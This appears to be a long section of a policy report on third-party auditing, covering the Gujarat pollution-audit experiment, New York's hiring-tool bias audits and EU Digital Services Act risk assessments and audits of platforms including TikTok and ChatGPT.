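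The researchers checked the auditors' reports by hiring engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73 percent of all plants in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

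Making up a reading just below the limit takes no effort, and the result looks less suspicious than a perfect score. A regulator that received test results from many platforms could look for the same excess of results just under the trigger.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers, working with the board, randomly chose about half of them for new audit rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others kept the old system.

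Under the new rules, plants could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. The fee covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.

Engineers also re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. If they picked visits independently, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had about an 11 percent chance of escaping every re-check. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

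False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due simply to more honest firms signing up.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because they released less into the water. This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to leave those readings uncapped, because they came from plants with long records of violations.

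Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

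### What the experiment cannot separate

The plants under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay may have had an effect of its own, because when it began in 2010, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the researchers didn't randomize this change separately, so something else could have caused the jump.

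They argue that the changes depended on one another. If only the fee had risen, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. Plants could still have hired the most lenient auditor if re-checks had been the only change. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking readings.

This is plausible, and it suggests that one cheap reform may not produce the same results. The FTC's 2020 order, for example, protects Facebook's assessor from dismissal by managers but doesn't require a second firm to repeat a random share of the assessor's tests.

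The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants might have found ways to influence the engineers who did the re-checks.

### From chimneys to feeds

In Gujarat, the law already specified what auditors should measure and what the limits were, so a second team could check their readings by measuring the same pipe ten days later. Reviewers could catch made-up results in a platform's tests in a similar way, by repeating the analysis on the raw data or by surveying a new random sample of users from the same groups.

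Rewarding accuracy would be harder, because honest results also vary. Suppose two honest teams each ran the earlier test on different girls, with 6,272 girls per group and a trigger of 0.05. Their results would differ by more than 0.025, half the trigger, about one time in three, so a bonus based on a single re-check would mostly reward luck. Gujarat's formula reduced this problem by averaging over nine pollutants, and a platform regulator could average over many tests.

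Averaging doesn't help when experts disagree about what to measure. Suppose one expert thinks a mood questionnaire captures the harm to teenagers and another thinks only diagnosed depression counts. Repeating the survey wouldn't show which expert is right, and a bonus for agreeing with the re-checker would encourage auditors to adopt the re-checker's opinion. Gujarat's rules could make auditors measure structural harm more honestly, but only after someone with a mandate has chosen the measure and the trigger.

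Random assignment also works best with many similar plants and many auditors. There are far fewer very large platforms, and an auditor might need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need to learn a lot about each client. Longer assignments would make auditors more competent but give them more time to become friendly with the company.

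### New York's bias audits

Discrimination by hiring software, like the harm a feed can do, shows up only when someone compares groups, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or selects people for jobs or promotion. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner whose department enforces the law, told the city council that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

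The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares the success rates of different groups. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The rates are 30 percent and 22.5 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

New York's law sets no minimum ratio, although the city council had a democratic mandate to decide how much bias was too much. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could keep using it under this law as long as it published the figure, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. The council hoped that publicity would put pressure on employers and help applicants avoid biased tools.

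### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had published the notice to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a manager's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the definition, and outsiders can't see how it makes hiring decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

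Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The public can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. Some may not use such software, while others may have put their audit on a page that nobody can find.

Some employers also paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then refused to publish unwelcome results, according to auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024). An employer might do so on legal advice, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. A discrimination case could cost much more than the maximum fine for a violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

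This probably helps explain why the published audits looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the students collected were below 0.8, yet auditors said in the interviews, which are only informal evidence, that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Gujarat's reforms wouldn't have solved this problem, because even an honest auditor can't inform the public if the client can withhold the report.

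A simple fix would have been for the city to require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it used no covered tool, with a short explanation. An employer that filed neither would then clearly be in breach, and inspectors could check a random sample of the statements. Platforms would need the same rule if they had to test only those changes that might affect users' health. Otherwise, a missing test could mean that the company had judged the change harmless.

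### Weak audits and weak enforcement

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found many more audits, but had to spend hundreds of hours looking for them. *Auditing the Audits* analyses all 116 that they found up to November 2024. In 53 percent, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' result, because the two collections differed and an audit with dozens of ratios is included in the 53 percent even if only one ratio is below 0.8.

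Many of the audits could reveal little about discrimination even when they followed the rules. In 83 percent of them, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the auditor didn't know it for most applicants. Employers could pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, so an audit might include little or no data from the employer that published it. Auditors could also use test data when there were too few real applicants. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which will make large groups look about equal however biased the tool is.

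Another weakness of the rules for scoring tools was that they required auditors to count how many people in each group scored above the median, when employers often interview only the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The audit gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, which the audit would not show even if all its numbers were correct.

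Auditors made some of these choices. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent the tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

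Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, a poor choice for a harm that individuals can't see. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department.

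The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. Even though these were only possible violations, the gap is too large for a few close calls to explain. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and it took another public body to discover that it wasn't doing its job.

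The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The law firm DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. Timko and Schmidt expect the same in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of a consultancy that sells these audits. Both firms would gain business if employers believed this prediction.

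### What third-party auditors need

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, from nursing homes to organic food, and reviewed research on what makes audits work. They concluded that a regulator or an accrediting body should ideally choose the auditors, or at least pay them from a central fund. Besides the Gujarat experiment, they cite studies showing that car owners tend to abandon emissions testers that fail their cars. Auditors also become more lenient when they hope to sell the client other services. The EU's Digital Services Act nevertheless lets platforms choose and pay their auditors, subject to rules on independence.

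The evidence on making auditors rotate between clients is more mixed. A study of nearly 17,000 audits found that inspectors were more lenient at suppliers they had visited before. But a new auditor knows less about the client. A regulator could keep the same technical staff auditing a platform for several years and change the person who signs the report.

Independent auditors are of little use without access to evidence. Every system in the comparison gives auditors some confidential information, but companies have often withheld it from auditors of algorithms. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, hired an auditor who reviewed the company's documents on one assessment but did not independently evaluate its data or models. METR saw far more at Anthropic, but only because the company chose to give it access.

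Companies often reply that access would expose trade secrets or private data. Raji and colleagues point to a US government laboratory that has companies run their face recognition models through a special interface, so it can test the software without taking possession of it. An auditor of a feed could similarly run its analysis on the platform's servers and receive only the results, though it would have to check that the platform had supplied complete data.

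Auditors also need training and common standards. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time, and a randomized trial showed that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent. In every third-party system in the comparison where the company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. New York's law did not require accreditation, so an auditor who used random scores had none to lose. But very detailed standards can lead auditors to tick boxes and overlook anything unusual.

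Uninvited researchers also need legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and researchers at the German group AlgorithmWatch said Instagram had threatened them with legal action. Raji and colleagues want accreditation open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. They also want professional standards that limit when an auditor can be held liable. An auditor who sold a company's secrets or misused its data could lose accreditation.

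After an audit, someone has to make sure the company acts on it. A public register of results would stop companies from hiding bad ones, and repeated audits would show whether promised repairs had worked. Outside researchers who kept testing Facebook's advertising still found discrimination in job and housing ads after the company had said it would stop.

Raji and colleagues also see a case for limited secrecy. The board that inspects American accounting firms keeps some of its criticisms private if a firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix them, but it would work badly for a harmful feed, because parents wouldn't know about the harm during that year. A better rule would make the company immediately publish the size of the harm, along with a deadline for reducing it and the penalty for missing it.

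## Risk assessments and independent audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission determines which online services must be audited, whereas New York let each employer decide whether the law required it to get an audit. The Commission, the EU's executive body, designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year, every designated company must assess the risks its services pose, hire a private firm to audit its compliance, and publish the results. The Commission can order changes and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, a legal summary.

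### One yearly cycle

Consider a video platform whose feed slightly lowers teenage girls' mood. Article 34 requires the company to look for "systemic risks" that arise from the design of its service, from the way it works or from the way people use it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining systemic risk*, sets out the Act's four categories:

1. the spread of illegal content
2. harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
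3. harm to civic debate, elections and public security
4. harm involving gender-based violence, public health, minors, or serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing

The effect on the girls' mood belongs in the fourth category. The Act sorts risks by subject, so any category can include both acute and structural harm. For each risk, the company must consider the role of its recommender system, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them.

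Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. It could redesign the interface, adapt the recommender system or check users' ages. It must also consider how each measure affects people's rights, because deleting too much lawful speech is also harmful. But the Act sets no threshold of harm at which the company must act. If the company found that girls' mood had fallen by 0.04 standard deviations, it would be the first to decide whether that was serious and whether a reminder to take a break was enough.

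Article 37 requires the company to hire an auditor at its own expense to check its compliance with this and many other duties, such as telling users why it removed a post. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the audit must include recommendations. The company then has a month to set out what it will do about them and explain why it is rejecting any of them.

Under Article 42, the company must send its assessment to the Commission promptly, but it has until three months after it receives the audit to publish the assessment, the audit and its reply. The first 19 services had to complete their first assessments by late August 2023. The public saw the first reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, a guide by researchers in Amsterdam. Engineers change feeds every week, so an assessment could be out of date by the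 time the public reads it 15 months later.

### Rules for the auditors

Article 37 bars a firm from auditing a company if it has sold that company other services on the same matters in the past year, and from selling it such services for a year after the audit. The audit fee may not depend on the result, and a firm may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. In Gujarat, the court limited factory auditors to three years. These rules prevent a company from paying directly for a good opinion, but the auditor still wants to be hired again the next year.

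The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed rules on audits. It requires the company to check that the audit firm is independent, and it doesn't exclude accountants who already audit the company's finances. Auditors have a right to access the company's data, staff, premises and test systems, and the company may not influence their choice of methods. On paper, this is much better access than OpenAI gave the evaluators it invited.

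For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the company's own benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why.

A single negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checked 50 duties and the company had an independent 6 percent chance of failing each one, it would have a 95 percent chance of a negative overall opinion. The conclusions on particular duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

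The regulation requires auditors to analyse whether the company identified its risks properly, whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, and whether its measures are effective. Part of the effectiveness check is comparing how the company dealt with the risks before and after each measure. However, auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks the company already uses, and they do not have to test an algorithm unless they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

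### The record from 2024 to 2026

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. In 2024, 16 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* identifies Wikipedia's audit report as the only one without a negative conclusion. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

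On individual duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 percent, while positive ones without comments rose from 72 to 79 percent. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in presenting the system as a success. The percentages also leave out every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. The results for particular duties in 2025 varied widely:

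| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce them (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Tell people what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

The last row suggests that auditors will fail a paying client when a duty is precise. An auditor can check whether someone who reported a post got a reply, and whether the reply explained how to appeal. Deciding what counts as a diligent assessment of teenagers' mental health is much harder. That vagueness probably explains some of the leniency on risk assessment that one might otherwise blame on the fee. It can't explain all the leniency, because a negative conclusion about a missing reply is also less damaging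 to the company than one about the design of its feed.

No complete count exists for 2026 because some companies had not published their reports by 1 December. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added to its assessment the risks of children under 13 getting onto the service and of criminals recruiting minors there.

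Companies may remove confidential information from the public versions of these reports, although the Commission receives the full text. The public copy of FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), its audit of X, omits the auditors' names. Companies also host the reports on their own sites, and Open Terms Archive, which tracks such documents, points out that nobody can verify whether a company has altered a report since publishing it.

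### Why auditors reached no conclusion on Facebook and TikTok

In 2024, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress declined to say whether these services had properly assessed and reduced their systemic risks. The Commission was already investigating all four services. EY left 14 provisions out of its Facebook audit, including the general duty to protect minors.

EY's stated reason was that the Commission might hold important evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold many conclusions in such cases. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

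Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that Article 37 doesn't let auditors skip assessing compliance with a duty because a regulator is investigating it. The Commission's regulation does let an auditor explain that it lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion, so the firms have some legal basis for what they did. But EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the only evidence EY lacked was evidence that somebody else might have. An auditor needs a high level of confidence, not certainty, and could reach a conclusion from the material it had. The Commission could solve much of this problem by stating that a later finding against the company doesn't by itself show that the auditor was negligent.

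FTI Consulting took a different approach at X, reaching conclusions even though the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data practices but did not produce it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It treated this purely as a safety measure, while FTI expected it to consider the risks of leaving the posts up as well.

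X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. For the next audit it hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. BDO reached no negative conclusions on the duties it did judge.

Albert sees the change as evidence that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor. The documents don't prove X's motive, and companies change auditors for ordinary reasons. AliExpress also changed firms that year. But the Act allowed X to choose a firm whose trade body had already said how it would handle an investigation. In Gujarat, factories couldn't choose their auditors, who were assigned at random.

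### Pornhub's two negative audits

The Commission designated Pornhub in December 2023, and the site's first public risk assessment appeared in July 2025. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that age checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting, Pornhub's auditor, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

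Researchers could test Pornhub's first argument because age checks have reached some places before others. They could compare how much traffic moved to other sites and how many minors still found pornography. Even if many adults moved, the checks might protect young children who come across the site by accident. The privacy argument depends on the kind of check. PYMNTS reports that Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, would rather have users' devices verify their age. That might expose less data to websites, but Pornhub can't make phone makers do it, and minors can still access the site in the meantime.

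FTI could judge the substance here because the standard was unusually clear. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, platforms can't rely on users to declare their own age, and high-risk content requires age verification. Anyone can test a one-click age declaration by clicking on it, but there is no such simple test for a feed's gradual effect on mood.

The audits of pornography sites also show how much can depend on the auditor. Stripchat received the only fully positive audit opinion of 2025. In 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat, Pornhub and two other sites had failed to protect minors. According to Engadget's *EU says Pornhub and others failed to stop minors accessing adult content*, all four relied on a single click to confirm that visitors were adults. Stripchat had therefore passed its audit with much the same age check as a site that failed its own.

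An outside review by the Digital Intimacy Coalition, a network that includes digital rights activists and sex workers, found wider problems, according to MLex's *Porn platforms’ risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026). Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos did not fully meet any of the review's nine criteria for a risk assessment. The reviewers criticised missing methods and a failure to consider AI-generated content.

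Two negative audits did not make Pornhub verify ages. An auditor can recommend a measure, and the company must respond to the recommendation, but only the Commission and the courts can force it to comply.

### Procedure without outcomes

Critics of the audits mainly object that auditors check whether a company followed a procedure, and that the company largely defines the standard. Holznagel found that when EY audited Facebook, it copied its criteria from the text of the Act and added Facebook's own definitions where there were any. For example, Facebook defined handling complaints "without undue delay" as handling them within 72 hours. EY's contract stated that it would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case where EY disputed one of Facebook's definitions.

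Data & Society warned that an auditor can be captured without being dishonest. The EU's elected lawmakers gave the Act a strong public mandate but left its hardest question, how much harm is too much, largely open. Under the Commission's later regulation, auditors are to start from the company's benchmarks, so the company may have already answered that question before the audit begins.

Auditors also avoided judging the ranking software. EY inspected YouTube's code and documents and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched the public description. But it expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

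YouTube's audit is the clearest example of the lack of outcome measures. YouTube had assessed the risk that its design could encourage addictive behaviour in children. Its auditor confirmed that minors got break reminders, limits on screen time, no autoplay and silent notifications at night. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* notes that neither the risk assessment nor the audit shows whether the features reduced compulsive use. YouTube could have compared the viewing time and sleep of teenagers with and without these features.

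Instagram's assessment also listed "time management tools" as a protection. Hardly any teenagers used one of these tools, "Take a Break", and an auditor who only confirmed that it existed would have missed this. Snap, which owns Snapchat, described how it limited harmful content but barely considered whether "streaks", which reward friends for exchanging messages every day, encourage excessive use.

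Some companies publish figures, but often about their own activity. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. That figure doesn't show how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled, or whether the labels changed what viewers believed.

Auditors reply that they have no agreed criteria. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, did not expect a common understanding of the criteria until the second round, and KPMG still saw a need for more guidance in January 2026. This is a reasonable defence for the first year, and the results on precise duties support it, but it doesn't explain why auditors made so little use of their right to data. An auditor can ask for every experiment in which a platform measured users' sleep or mood, and report the results, without an official threshold.

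X replied that it shouldn't have to act on an auditor's reading of a law that the Commission was still interpreting. This argument would be more convincing if X had proposed its own reading and tested its measures against it.

The Commission's regulation describes the audits as one source among several for regulators. The Commission also expected publication to increase transparency greatly, and to some extent it has. Before 2024, outsiders couldn't read Facebook's definition of a prompt reply or compare YouTube's assessment of addiction with Snap's. In November 2025, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published their first joint report on systemic risks. They judged the companies' measures generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*. But they relied heavily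 on the companies' own filings, so the report is weak evidence that users were better off.

SNV's *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, a German think tank's response to the draft regulation, criticized the use of metrics for how likely or serious a risk is and recommended describing risks through scenarios. Scenarios work well for rare events such as election interference, for which any probability would be mostly guesswork. But a platform can use holdout tests to measure slow harm to millions of users.

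The regulation's comparison of risks before and after a measure gives auditors a reason to ask for tests with a holdout group, because a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead them. If a platform silenced notifications in June and teenagers slept longer in July, the school holidays might be the reason. A holdout group that still got the notifications would separate the effect of silencing them from the effect of the holidays.

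Auditors would also have to verify the numbers they received. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the first reports on all 19 services and found serious weaknesses in how auditors had checked the platforms' published data. For illegal content, an auditor could draw a random sample of posts and have lawyers classify them. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines this approach. For structural harm, the auditor would need the raw results of the company's experiments, including any it stopped early.

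### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 allows for a check that the company neither chooses nor pays for. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the request, the company must provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but the regulator decides. A separate rule covers data that is public on the platform.

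Researchers' access to platform data could make up for several weaknesses of the audits. A university team doesn't depend on the platform for future business. It can choose a question that the company left out of its assessment, such as whether streaks keep 14-year-olds awake, and spend two years on it. The Commission's detailed rules on access list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers may request. Someone studying Instagram could therefore ask for the results of experiments like those Meta kept internal, if they concern risks in the EU.

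The detailed rules on researchers' access to platforms' internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms came under the Act. KPMG reports that no researcher requested internal data during the period covered by the 2025 audits. Where auditors assessed these duties, they nevertheless gave mostly positive conclusions, because the companies had written policies and set up forms. On access to data already public on the platforms, auditors reached no conclusion for 24 percent of services, mainly because of the Commission's investigations.

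Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but it doesn't let them run an experiment or order the company to run one. Logs might show that girls who watch more fitness videos report lower mood, but not whether the videos are the cause, and the company may never have run a test that could settle this. The Commission could require large platforms to run a few holdout tests a year on questions that outside researchers propose.

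### What designation will require of ChatGPT

In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. This brought the total to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT is due in December 2026.

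OpenAI will have to consider the same four categories of risk as a social network. ChatGPT might help someone commit a crime, reveal private information, give voters false answers or harm users' mental health. The law now requires the company to assess serious risks to users' wellbeing, which the evaluators it invited in autumn 2026 were not studying.

Other companies' 2026 assessments show how differently OpenAI could approach its own. Google added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X was under investigation over sexual images generated by its chatbot, Grok, but its assessment mostly discussed AI-generated images as material that people make elsewhere and post on X. OpenAI can't blame other services, because its own model generates the answers.

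How much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover could be disputed. OpenAI could argue that conversations that never involve a web search, such as a person's nightly talks about a divorce, fall outside a search engine. Article 34 supports a broader reading because it covers risks from the service's design, its related systems and how people use it. A narrow reading would leave out the conversations in which emotional dependence is most likely to develop.

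OpenAI will also have to decide which changes need an assessment before launch. A new model that is warmer towards lonely users could have a critical impact on their wellbeing, even if the company calls it a routine update. In the first round, at least three audits recommended that companies write clearer policies on when a launch needs its own assessment, but did not identify which launches should have had one. An auditor of ChatGPT would be more useful if it examined a list of every model change and challenged the company's choices about which ones to assess.

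The Commission's regulation already mentions chat functions based on large language models. The auditor should examine the company's controls and then choose tests based on how robust they are. Simulated conversations could reveal whether ChatGPT encourages self-harm or whether its safeguards weaken after several hours, but they can't show whether real users see less of their friends after six months. Measuring that would take a long holdout test, and the auditor would need to check who was in each group.

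An audit of Roblox will need a different emphasis because so many of its users are children. The regulation tells auditors to learn how minors use a service, whether its age checks work, and whether it can detect adults whose behavior is likely to harm minors.

The first audit of ChatGPT will cover the period from December 2026, and the auditor has until December 2027 to finish it. The Commission will receive OpenAI's assessment long before then, but the company may wait until about March 2028 to publish it.

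## The European Commission as judge of TikTok's and Meta's assessments

The European Commission can judge a company's risk assessment without waiting for an audit. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of its "For You" feed leading viewers into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos that can damage their mental health. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that EU officials called this their first direct challenge to a major social network's engagement-based recommender system. Investigators deliberately studied only videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, so better content moderation would not have solved the problem.

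### What TikTok had assessed

TikTok had already identified this risk as "Concentrated Content" in its 2025 assessment, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company acknowledged that its recommendations could narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching such content could harm wellbeing even when each video was allowed.

However, TikTok didn't rate this risk separately. It put it in a broad category with dangerous challenges, social comparison and long sessions, and gave the whole category one set of ratings. Severity was "medium-high" and probability "likely", and TikTok judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "medium". If TikTok had halved the number of dangerous challenges on the platform while rabbit holes stayed as common as before, the category's rating could have improved, and readers would not have known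 that only the challenges had declined.

The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok didn't disclose how much repetition the software allows. If it allows one such video in every ten, a teenager who watches 300 videos a day could still see 30 about weight loss.

To support the "medium" rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola points out, removals can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also reported how many people used its wellbeing tools, rather than what the tools achieved.

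The company may have had much better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 percent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. But withholding changes from a group that size is a holdout test, and TikTok could have used it to find out whether the changes reduced repetition and, with a survey, whether users felt better. The case also shows the danger of such tests, because TikTok left millions of people with a version of the feed that it had reason to think was riskier.

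### The evidence and the changes sought

Commission officials said they had spent two and a half years building the means to investigate. They obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The videos followed trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", and each video can look harmless on its own.

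Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation of how a rabbit hole forms. The feed treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest and recommends more of the same. If a girl who is unhappy with her body watches a weight-loss video to the end because it upsets her, the feed still counts this as interest. She can press "not interested", but the Commission found that the feed prioritizes viewing time over such choices. Officials added that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

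One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is right if the aim is to show repetition, because investigators can count similar videos before and after pressing a button. Amnesty International ran a similar test from outside the company. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes how a few sad videos led a child's account to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour, some of them about suicidal thoughts. Such tests show that the feed can do this, but not how often it happens to real users.

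Counting videos also can't show that repetition makes people ill, since teenagers who are already unhappy may look for sad videos. Demokraatti's *Komissiolta runtua Tiktokille* (2026), a Finnish news report, quotes the Commission on possible harms, including anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders. The Commission's public summary doesn't estimate how many people the feed has harmed or how badly.

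Legally, the Commission may not need an estimate of the harm. It can prove a breach by showing that TikTok never properly studied how often its feed produces these sequences, or that its safeguards leave most of the repetition in place. The Commission can therefore enforce the law even when the company has never run the experiment that would measure the harm.

The remedy is harder to justify without that experiment. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, and might achieve less than the Commission hopes because likes can produce rabbit holes too. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts also seemed sensible, but Instagram's tests found no measurable improvement in wellbeing. The Commission could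 ask TikTok to try the new feed on a random group of users first, which would make regular testing the most useful of the changes it wants.

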